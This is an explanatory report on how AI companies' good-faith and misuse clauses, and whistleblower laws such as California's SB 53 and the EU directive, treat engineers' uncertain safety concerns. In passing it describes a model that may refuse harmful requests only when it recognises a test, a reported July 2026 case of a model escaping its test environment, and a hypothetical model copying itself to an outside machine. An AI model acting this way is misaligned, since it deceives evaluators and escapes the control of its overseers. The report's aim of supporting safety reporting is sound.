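# Good-faith and misuse rules in internal reporting channels, and their effect on engineers' safety concerns

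## What a reporting channel asks of the person who reports

An internal reporting channel is a route inside a company, such as a hotline, a mailbox or a named officer, for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Companies usually attach conditions to these channels. They promise protection to people who report in good faith and ask for enough detail to investigate, and many warn that a false or malicious report can lead to discipline. These conditions suit reports of theft or harassment well enough. Developers of advanced AI now also use these channels to receive concerns from engineers who suspect that a system may do harm later but cannot prove it. People who study and run such channels disagree about whether the conditions keep those engineers quiet.

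What an internal channel requires of people who report matters because insiders tend to try that route first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), states that insiders did so in 75% of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in 2021. That figure comes from finance and excludes everyone who reported only within the company, so the true share is probably higher.

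### One report from intake to closure

*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out four steps for handling a report: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. ISO reviewed the guideline in 2026 and kept it as the current version.

Suppose a finance clerk at an AI company finds a hotel invoice among a sales manager's expenses. It covers three nights in Chicago, on dates when the clerk was in meetings with the manager in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), written for its own staff, shows where a report like hers would go. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Someone then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns it to a team, such as Compliance or Employee Relations. At this stage, called triage, the company decides what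 kind of report it has, how urgent it is and who should handle it. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved, and in this case would probably call the hotel. The investigator then decides whether the manager broke a law or a company policy, discusses the finding with human resources, and settles any discipline with the appropriate manager.

OpenAI promises to tell the clerk when it has resolved the matter and, barring extenuating circumstances, to update her within 30 days of her report. For some kinds of cases, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation, which is adverse treatment of someone because they raised a concern. Dismissal and demotion are obvious examples. OpenAI also counts a pattern of isolating the person, and ISO goes further by including a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm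 to them.

The clerk has made a misconduct report, meaning a report that an identifiable person or unit has broken a law or policy. The investigator has a name, a rule, a document and three dates to work with, and can expect to determine whether the rule was broken.

### What "good faith" can mean

While examining a report, the company may also judge the person who made it, usually by whether they acted in good faith. People use "good faith" to mean several different demands, and a reporter can meet some of them without meeting the others.

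The least demanding requirement is honest belief, which means the reporter must think her report is true. A clerk who misreads the dates meets it, however careless she was, but one who invents the Chicago invoice does not.

Reasonable belief adds the requirement that a person with similar knowledge in the same position could hold the belief, whether or not it proves true. ISO's version is slightly stricter, since it refers to a belief that another person in the same circumstances *would* hold. ISO applies the test at the time of reporting, so a later finding that the clerk was wrong does not count against her. What she has to believe also matters. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred", or that an AI safety concern "needs to be further addressed". The clerk can meet that standard while thinking it quite possible that the hotel got the dates wrong.

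Absence of malice concerns motive, so a person can report honestly and still fail to meet that requirement. The English courts separated honesty from motive in 2004 in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*. According to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*, Mrs Street had alleged wrongdoing by a senior manager. An investigation cleared the manager and attributed the allegations to "mischief-making", and Mrs Street was dismissed after disciplinary proceedings. She claimed whistleblower protection under UK law and lost, because the employment tribunal found that personal antagonism had driven her. The Court of Appeal agreed that honest belief was not enough. But it held that a tribunal should find bad faith only where the ulterior motive was the dominant or predominant one, according to Litigation Letter's *Whistle-blower's good faith*. Parliament has since changed the rule,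 but the distinction is still useful because a company that writes "good faith" into its policy without defining it leaves staff to guess whether their motives count.

Substantiation can mean the support a company demands from the reporter at the start, or the support its investigators look for and may not have found by the end. OpenAI warns staff that it might be unable to investigate a report that is "too vague", which is a practical demand at the start and does not affect the reporter's protection. An investigator who cannot confirm a claim at the end has learned something about the evidence but very little about whether the reporter lied. It is easy to move from finding a claim unsupported to concluding that the reporter acted in bad faith. In the Street case, the investigators concluded both that the allegations had no foundation and that mischief lay behind them.

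A clerk who detests the sales manager but has the forged invoice as evidence meets every requirement except absence of malice. A colleague who holds no grudge and repeats canteen gossip about the manager may be honest but still lack a reasonable belief.

### Losing protection and being punished

A reporter who fails one of these demands may fall under a misuse clause, a rule that removes protection from reports classed as false, malicious or outside the channel's scope, or that punishes the people who make them. Removing protection means that the company's promise not to retaliate no longer covers the reporter. Punishment takes a further act, such as a warning or a dismissal. Under OpenAI's definition of good faith, staff who raise concerns that they know to be false or misleading get no protection, but the definition names no penalty. Mrs Street's employer punished her by dismissing her,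 and the tribunal declined to protect her from the dismissal.

For an engineer in the United States, losing a policy's protection may be little different from being penalized. Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cautions that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless the company expressly grants them and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. Where no statute covers the report, losing the company's promise can therefore mean losing the only protection available, even if the policy sets out no penalty.

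### An engineer who is not sure

Hanna, an invented engineer at an AI company, runs safety tests on a model before its release. Her team gives the model requests it should refuse and counts the refusals, and managers consider the count when they decide whether to launch. Hanna suspects that the model does well partly because something in the prompts marks them as a test. To check, she writes forty pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same harmful request, once in the format of a test and once in the style of an ordinary customer.

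In 26 pairs, the model responds the same way to both versions. In 11 it refuses the test version and complies with the customer version, and in 3 it does the reverse. If the format made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 would still occur about one time in seventeen. Hanna also chose the prompts herself, and a colleague who has read them thinks the customer versions just sound less harmful.

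If Hanna is right, the tests overstate how safe the model is, and the company may find out only after release, perhaps when a later version runs with more freedom to act. If she is wrong, she has taken up other people's time in the week before a launch. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a rule. The release process required the tests, her team ran them, and the numbers in the report are correct. She is not accusing anyone, and no harm has happened yet.

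She has a speculative risk concern, which is a worry about a possible future harm that the reporter thinks worth examining but cannot yet show to be likely. As a real example, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 say in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that they had warned colleagues about potential new model designs that could speed up progress while making the systems harder to understand or control. A warning about a design that a company might adopt need not involve any misconduct.

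Hanna has trouble with the demands that the clerk met without much thought. Suppose she thinks there is about a one in three chance that her suspicion is correct. Then she does not, strictly, believe it, though she does believe that her forty pairs came out as they did and that somebody should look further. That is enough under OpenAI's definition, because the belief it requires is about the need for attention. ISO's definition requires a reasonable belief that "the information is true", which she satisfies if the information is her results but may not satisfy if it is her suspicion. Comparing her with another person in her position does not settle much either, since her colleague is in nearly the same position and disagrees.

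The reporter's motive can also be questioned. A safety concern raised just before a launch is also an objection to the launch, and if Hanna has argued with the launch manager for months, someone can easily attribute her report to the quarrel. Testing her concern properly might take several thousand prompts, a second person to write them, and access to records of real use, and she would need a reviewer's help to get any of these. If the company requires solid evidence before it will look, it is asking her for evidence that only an investigation could produce.

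Hanna's worry could still fit ISO's broad definition of wrongdoing, which covers acts or omissions that can cause harm and expressly includes risks to public safety and future harm. She could describe the launch decision as an omission, saying that the managers relied on a test without checking whether it measured what they thought. But then she would be accusing the managers, which she never set out to do, and an investigation in ISO's sense would still have to establish that wrongdoing had occurred or was likely to occur.

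Some companies deal with this by separating the two kinds of report. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2024) listed AI safety only under violations of law, regulation or company policy. The 2026 policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns. Compliance staff review these with subject experts, and OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the matter to senior leadership or a safety committee of the board, or conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling. Anthropic likewise lists both a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its published safety commitments.

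A review of this sort suits Hanna better than an investigation because it can begin without anyone having done anything wrong. However, it might not finish before her launch next week. OpenAI's account of misconduct reports gives targets of two business days and 30 days, but OpenAI sets no deadline for a safety review.

A similar difficulty arises when someone reports outside the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a serious risk may violate neither a law nor a company policy, and that existing laws on reporting danger are based on how serious and how likely the risk is. They also warn that protecting only reports of broken company policies would give companies a reason to adopt weak ones. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee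 who foresaw the breakout of July 2026, in which an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They argue that such a person should not have to identify a broken statute before warning the government. Their employee, however, already believes that the model poses a "substantial and specific" danger. Hanna has not reached that belief, and she cannot say how likely the danger is. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch favour, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

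### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone argues that an engineer should have to be certain before reporting a concern. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, includes a question on whether a company's policy protects reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. Four companies answered yes. The dispute is over the policy's effect before anyone applies it, when an engineer reads or half remembers it and decides whether to write anything down. If the engineer's suspicion is sound but they stay silent because they fear the consequences of being wrong, the company loses a report it needed. There are three main views on how far the rules deter true reports and what to do about it.

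One view is that companies should keep the rules, because the rules protect people from false accusations and keep the channel usable, while an honest engineer has little to fear from a clause aimed at liars. Another is that companies should loosen them, because an unsure engineer will take conditions designed for provable wrongdoing as a sign that her kind of report is unwelcome or risky. A third is that the wording matters much less than how companies treat people who report, because engineers watch what happened to the last person who spoke up and whether anyone acted on the report.

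A person can hold more than one of these views. Karl Koch is one of the three writers who want the law to cover risks even when no statute is broken. He also leads AIWI, which advises insiders to judge a channel by how the company has treated earlier reporters and how independent the people running it are.

The OpenAI firings help explain why some people hold the third view. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced in October that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and all three fear that the company's messages about their departure have made remaining employees less willing to disagree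 openly. Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right, and an engineer in Hanna's position may not be able to either. Redrafting a good-faith clause would not address OpenAI's stated reason for the firings, which was the handling of information.

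## What AI companies' published policies say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for employees who report safety problems internally. Both let employees report without proof and protect those whose reasonable beliefs turn out to be wrong. The rules differ on which concerns the channels accept and whether a reporter's motives matter. Hanna would find OpenAI's rules easier to satisfy than Anthropic's.

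OpenAI published its policy first, in October 2024. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page text with a thirteen-page one, which AIWI judged the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* lists no later version of either policy.

### OpenAI's two tracks

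OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately, and the distinction depends partly on intent. Its examples of misconduct include any violation of AI safety law, but only intentional violations of the company's own safety policies. Its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. An engineer who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know which kind of report to make, because she cannot tell whether the team skipped it intentionally. She can send the report to the Compliance team either way.

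OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society, so a concern can qualify even if no one has broken a rule. The examples include emerging risks from new capabilities and gaps in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Hanna's suspicion that the model recognises her team's tests clearly fits this definition.

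Hanna might still hesitate over when to use the channel. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context, and asks them to escalate concerns that those discussions are not addressing. The policy also says they can escalate "at any time" to Compliance or through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that accepts anonymous reports. Hanna therefore doesn't have to exhaust ordinary discussions first, but someone who remembers only the advice about them could easily think she does.

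OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is reasonable advice for someone who lost an argument about a product feature, but it is less helpful to Hanna, who worries that sensible people may be relying on a faulty measurement. She could answer yes to all of OpenAI's questions and talk herself out of reporting, although OpenAI goes on to say that safety concerns are important to raise.

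OpenAI's clearest encouragement for unsure reporters is in the part on misconduct, where staff who do not know whether behaviour amounts to misconduct are told to "tell us anyway". The part on AI safety is less direct, though it encourages people to raise risks early, and managers must support staff who speak up while unsure. An appendix for the European Union protects good-faith reports when the reporter is uncertain how EU law applies. It does little for Hanna, who is uncertain about how a model behaves.

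#### Careless and incomplete reports

OpenAI's policy leaves unclear whether the company would protect an employee whose report is sincere but unreasonable. Suppose an engineer glances at a server log, mistakes a routine backup for a model copying itself to an outside machine, and reports it without checking. She believes her report, but a colleague with similar knowledge would not, so she lacks the reasonable belief that OpenAI requires for good faith. She also falls outside the company's description of bad faith, because she does not know that her report is false or misleading.

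The word "misleading" also covers reports that contain no false sentence. If Hanna submitted only the 11 pairs that support her suspicion, and left out the 3 that point the other way and the 26 that showed no difference, every result in her report would be accurate. But she would lose protection if she knew that the selection gave the wrong impression. She can avoid that by including all 40 pairs and explaining how she chose them, even if the evidence is weak.

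Hanna could get into trouble for trying to strengthen her evidence. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes improper system access, mishandling restricted data, misusing customer data and, except where the law protects it, taking company documents outside OpenAI's systems. Hanna wants to compare her test results with records of real use. If she opened those records without permission, OpenAI could investigate how she got her evidence even while it protected her for raising the concern. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) also distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements prohibit except in legally protected disclosures. An engineer who believes she needs proof may therefore take a bigger risk than one who reports a suspicion and asks someone else to check it.

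#### What a safety review examines

OpenAI's safety review checks who is making a decision and what they know, so it can end without determining whether Hanna is right about the model. If the reviewers find that the launch managers read her results, discussed them and decided to proceed, they could close the matter as a properly made business decision without anyone running the several thousand prompts that would test her suspicion.

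OpenAI employees can escalate a concern if they think the managers lack necessary information, and the company sets no level of proof for doing so. It promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review ends, and warns that reasonable people may still disagree about the result. AIWI points out that the policy gives no right of appeal and does not make clear how independent Compliance is.

The arrangement requires very little of Hanna at the start, which suits a speculative concern. But OpenAI promises only to consider what she sends, not to find out whether she is right.

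### Anthropic's channel for one policy

Anthropic's published reporting rules cover only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, set levels of model capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that arrangement with a more flexible one, under which Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports on what its models can do, what could go wrong and whether development should continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

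To report in good faith under the RSP rules, an employee must reasonably believe that the allegation *could* be true and must have no malicious intent. The belief requirement is easy to meet, since someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that a team broke the RSP can honestly say it could have. OpenAI's definition does not mention motive, so the RSP rules are stricter on that point.

Malicious intent should mean more than dislike. Hanna may be angry with the launch manager and still report because she is worried about the model. Mixed motives are harder to judge, as the Street case showed, and a rule against malicious intent does not by itself specify how much ill will is too much. Other people will also judge Hanna's intent, perhaps after reading months of irritable messages.

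#### Naming a specific violation

Anthropic asks anyone reporting a suspected violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy for names, dates and the specific violation. It does not ask them to prove these details, which may turn out to be wrong, but they have to know the policy well enough to say which requirement someone may have breached.

Anthropic's record of past lapses shows that identifying a reportable violation can be easy or hard. In its public log of changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. Anyone who knew the dates and the RSP's deadline could have reported that. The company also said that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step, though it judged the risk of having seriously underestimated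 the models to be low. The second lapse is closer to Hanna's case, because a test might not have measured what people thought it did. Anthropic still counted it as falling short of the RSP, so a weak test can be a reportable violation if the RSP sets a standard for testing.

Whether Hanna could report her concern this way depends on what her forty prompts are about. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) says the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in important fields. If her prompts ask for help with a biological weapon, and a Risk Report relies on the refusal count, she can argue that the report overstates the safeguards. If they ask for help with credit card fraud, her concern probably falls outside the RSP, even though the test would have the same flaw.

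The 2026 rewrite may also have made violations harder to identify. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Under that rule, an engineer could say that the company had crossed the threshold. Under a more flexible policy, she may have to argue that the company weighed the risks badly, which looks much more like an ordinary disagreement. Violations of formal requirements, such as a missed Risk Report, are still easy to identify.

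#### Reports outside the RSP

Anthropic tells staff not to use the RSP channel for reports they *know* fall outside the policy, but those who are unsure may still file. A general clause in the same document says that violating the policy can lead to discipline, including dismissal. On the broadest reading, these two provisions would allow Anthropic to punish an employee for knowingly using the wrong channel, even if her report was entirely true. There is no public sign that Anthropic has applied the clause to a reporter. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at the company since the institute's summer 2025 assessment.

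Anthropic's engineers can raise concerns outside the RSP in the general forum for safety suggestions, or through an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services. AIWI noted in December 2025 that separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct, and found it unclear how the RSP rules related to them. The institute's 2026 assessment is still based only on the RSP policy.

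Anthropic has claimed a wider scope for its reporting rules than its published document shows. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, it said that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a violation of any specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. OpenAI and Google gave the same answer. If Anthropic's answer is accurate, the wording that would help Hanna most is probably in an unpublished document. Anthropic's staff can presumably read that document, so the lack of publication affects outside assessments more than Hanna's choice of channel.

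#### Asking before reporting

The February 2026 revision added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about potential RSP violations. Anthropic released the change internally that month and posted it publicly on 24 March. Hanna could use this route to ask whether the RSP allows the company to rely on a refusal test that the model may recognise as a test. She would not have to accuse the launch managers or first decide that anyone had broken a rule.

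An informal inquiry does not start the formal noncompliance process, which lowers the stakes for Hanna and for the managers whose work she is questioning. But she may get an answer without an investigation. If the person who answers tells her that the RSP does not cover her test, she has learned which channel not to use, but nobody has checked the model. An informal inquiry therefore helps most when an engineer is unsure about the rules, and an engineer who is unsure about the facts may still need someone to run more tests.

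### When evidence starts to matter

Employees can report under either policy without proof, but evidence affects what the company does next. OpenAI assigns a misconduct report to an investigation team if it contains a "credible allegation" of a potential violation. A report that a manager "is up to something with the safety numbers" would probably be too vague to qualify. A report that he removed twelve failed tests from a named file last Tuesday gives an investigator something to check, even if the reporter has no copy of the original. Anthropic asks for names and dates, which can also give investigators something to check.

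Substantiation also matters at the end of Anthropic's process, because corrective action and prompt notice to the board follow when the company has substantiated a report. Waiting for findings makes sense before disciplining someone, but the case for it is weaker when the board needs to know about a danger. Suppose investigators think there is a one in five chance that a safety test has missed a serious capability, but cannot settle the question before a launch. They have not substantiated a violation, yet directors might reasonably want to hear about it before the model is released. An executive could still tell them under a rule about prompt notice, but would have to choose to do so.

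OpenAI ties notice to different conditions. In misconduct cases, it may inform the board's Audit Committee depending on how serious the allegations are, and it lists this step before fact-finding. Its safety reviewers can also take an unproven concern to a board committee when they think that appropriate. Both steps are optional, so Hanna cannot insist on them, but they allow a serious concern to reach directors before it is resolved.

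### Rules at other developers

The other large developers publish much less. Google's public code of conduct, which applies to employees and the extended workforce, describes reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. Google told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has no public policy of its own.

Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which the company shares with the people it covers but does not publish. Meta also told the institute that it was developing a procedure for AI risks that would let employees report breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.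 Hanna might be able to report a breach of the framework, but with only forty hand-picked prompts she could not yet claim a specific and substantial danger.

xAI says its employees have "whistleblower protections" when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Its internal policy is not public. In the 2025 survey, xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations as concerns its policy explicitly covered, and Hanna knows of no such violation.

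Mistral, the French developer, says it has a formal whistleblower policy, which it has not published, and an anonymous channel for users to report potential issues or suspected fraud. In its code of ethics, Alibaba tells employees to report violations of law or company policy to a compliance officer, promises no retaliation, and refers to separate whistleblower procedures. The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, and Z.ai skipped that part of the survey.

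The institute's summaries of these seven companies' rules mention no requirement to provide evidence when first making a report and no punishment for frivolous reports. This is weak evidence that such rules do not exist, because a short summary can omit a clause and several of the policies are not public. An employee at one of these companies would need to check the internal text before relying on the public description.

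### What the good-faith scores measure

The institute also scores companies' good-faith provisions from 0 to 10. To get full marks, a company must have a clear standard of good faith or reasonable cause that protects honest mistakes, and must meet a high burden of proof before it can punish someone for a false report. The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's earlier assessment.

| Company | 2025 score | 2026 score | Main material behind the 2026 assessment |
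|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 10 | Published RSP reporting policy |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 | Published Raising Concerns Policy |
| Google | 10 | 10 | Survey answers |
| Meta | 5 | 10 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 10 | 10 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | Code of ethics |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | No public policy found |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | No public policy found |
| Mistral | Not listed | 0 | No public policy found |

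Companies can receive the same score on very different evidence. Outsiders can read OpenAI's definition and debate how it applies to the engineer who mistook a backup for an escape. The assessment of xAI relies on survey answers, and the survey's question about good faith allowed only "yes" or "no". Meta does not appear in the published 2025 survey answers but responded in 2026, so its rise from 5 to 10 may reflect better information about an existing rule. The institute gives 0 when it has no information, so a zero does not show that a company punishes honest mistakes.

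OpenAI also deserves slightly less than full marks. Its policy sets no burden of proof for deciding whether a reporter knew her report was false, and does not name who would decide. The definition also does not clearly protect an honest mistake like that of the careless engineer with the server log.

Even a perfect clause would be weak evidence of whether engineers hold back reports. An engineer may never have read it, or may have read it but not trust the company. The concern may also fall outside the policy, as Hanna's apparently would at xAI, despite its score of 10. The institute assesses reporting culture separately for this reason, and warns that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its reasonable-looking policy. Readers also can't use the scores to compare stricter and looser wording among the five companies with public policies or survey answers, because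 all five now have the same score.

A better measure would include what employees think and do. The institute's benchmark for a healthy culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. In 2026, all nine companies scored 0 on whether they regularly measure how well their reporting systems work through metrics such as the share of anonymous reports, retaliation incidents and reporters' satisfaction. Those metrics would describe people who had used the channel, so to learn about deterrence, a company would also have to ask employees whether they had considered reporting and decided against it.

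## How the law treats mistaken, unproven and malicious reports

An internal policy seldom gives an engineer rights she can enforce, so if her employer breaks its promise not to retaliate, she will usually need a statute. The main whistleblower laws protect people who make reasonable mistakes, and few of them withdraw protection because of a bad motive. The subject of Hanna's report is more likely to be a problem, because most of these laws cover breaches of law or serious dangers, and she suspects only that a test may be misleading.

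The table compares laws in California, the European Union and the United Kingdom with a bill pending in the US Congress. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the only one of the three laws written specifically for AI developers.

| Law | Belief the reporter needs | Effect of a bad motive | Knowingly false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Reasonable cause to believe | None stated | No protection, no separate penalty |
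| SB 53, anonymous channel | Belief in good faith | None stated, but the Act does not define good faith | No right to use the channel, no separate penalty |
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Reasonable grounds to believe | None | No protection, and member states must set penalties |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Up to 25% off compensation | No protection, no separate penalty |
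| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Reasonable belief | None stated | No protection, no separate penalty |

### California's two tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

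Under the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it shows that the developer is either creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk or has violated SB 53's transparency rules. She can report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A conversation with her manager can therefore qualify for protection, even if she never uses a hotline.

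Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee may use if she "believes in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or violation of the same kind. The two tests differ because reasonable cause depends on what the evidence would support, while good faith seems to depend only on whether she is sincere. Another part of SB 53 supports that reading. It exempts a company's statements about risk from the ban on misleading statements if they were made in good faith *and* were reasonable under the circumstances. The second condition would be redundant if good faith included reasonableness. A court could still interpret "good faith" differently in the part on reporting.

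The engineer who mistook a routine backup for a model copying itself could use the anonymous channel because she sincerely believed her report. But she might have no protection if her manager found out who she was and demoted her. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, identifies this gap. It also warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

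Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argues that a good-faith standard would make protection simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. It would protect an engineer who is careless but honest. Hanna probably needs it less, because she has written down how she ran her test and what happened, which gives her reasonable cause to believe something is wrong. It is harder to say whether the problem is a danger SB 53 covers.

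SB 53 also bars developers from adopting a rule that prevents protected disclosures. A policy that required proof before a covered employee could warn her manager of a catastrophic danger would probably violate this ban, because an employee can have reasonable cause with far less than proof. A clause that punished careless reports would be harder to challenge, since a careless reporter may not have had reasonable cause.

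### The danger a Californian reporter must describe

Only "covered employees" can claim SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill refers simply to "employees", and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

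Nobody knows yet exactly whom the definition covers. LawAI points out that it might include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Hanna runs safety tests before release, so she has a good claim under the broad reading and an uncertain one under the narrow reading. A contractor doing the same work would normally have no claim.

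A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

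These categories matter a good deal to Hanna because her test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests from people. Her concern could fit them if she tests requests for help with a biological weapon. Requests for help attacking a hospital's computers probably fall outside them, however many patients might die, because a person would be directing the attack. The same exclusion applies to credit card fraud.

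Suppose the prompts do concern biological weapons. Hanna thinks there is a one in three chance that the test format affects the model's answers. If she also thinks such a flaw would have a one in a hundred chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack, she would put the overall chance at about one in 300. SB 53 sets no minimum probability. A court could find that one in 300 is a material risk when so many lives are at stake, or that a danger that depends on two guesses is not specific and substantial. LawAI worries that this kind of uncertainty will discourage potential whistleblowers, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

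#### Reporting a misleading statement instead

Hanna may do better to report a possible violation of SB 53's transparency rules. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If the refusal count is inflated and Hanna's company cites it as evidence that its model will not help with biological weapons, that statement could be misleading.

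Managers who have never heard of the forty pairs could probably rely on the exemption for reasonable statements. Once Hanna has shown them her results, they would find it harder to argue that publishing the same number without a caveat was reasonable. So a report can change what the company may lawfully publish even if it doesn't settle the facts about the model.

She also would not need to be a covered employee to make this kind of report. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of law. According to LawAI, this includes violations of SB 53.

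#### Reports that are part of the job

An employer might argue that Hanna did not blow the whistle at all, because it pays her to find problems with safety tests. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, call reports made as part of the job "duty speech" and recommend protecting them expressly. SB 53's own section does not mention them. The employer's argument should still be weak there, because the Act defines covered employees by their responsibility for these risks, and excluding duty speech would leave almost nobody protected.

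If the company dismissed Hanna and she sued, she would have to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge considering a temporary order to protect her must take into account the "chilling effect" on other covered employees.

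SB 53 also gives unproven reports a way to reach the board. At least once a quarter, a large developer must share disclosures made through the anonymous channel, and its responses to them, with officers and directors. This duty applies whether or not investigators have confirmed a report, whereas Anthropic's policy makes prompt notice to the board depend on substantiation. The duty does not extend to any officer or director whom the reporter has accused. Because sharing is only required quarterly, a concern about an imminent launch may reach the board too late.

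### Reasonable suspicion in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires EU member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. Under *Article 6 Conditions for protection of reporting persons* (2019), people qualify for this protection if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it and fell within the directive's scope. An engineer can therefore keep her protection even if she was wrong about what happened or whether the directive covers it, as long as the mistake was reasonable.

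The directive's preamble makes motive irrelevant to protection. An engineer who detests the launch manager has the same protection as one who likes him if they have the same grounds for their reports. Under the preamble, reasonable suspicions qualify even without positive evidence, but unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay do not. Hanna ran the prompts herself and can show the answers, so her suspicion is clearly more than a rumour. The colleague repeating canteen gossip about the sales manager would probably not qualify.

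Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the directive has applied to breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. Staff can report a suspected breach inside the company or directly to the authorities. The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has its own whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch both advised on it.

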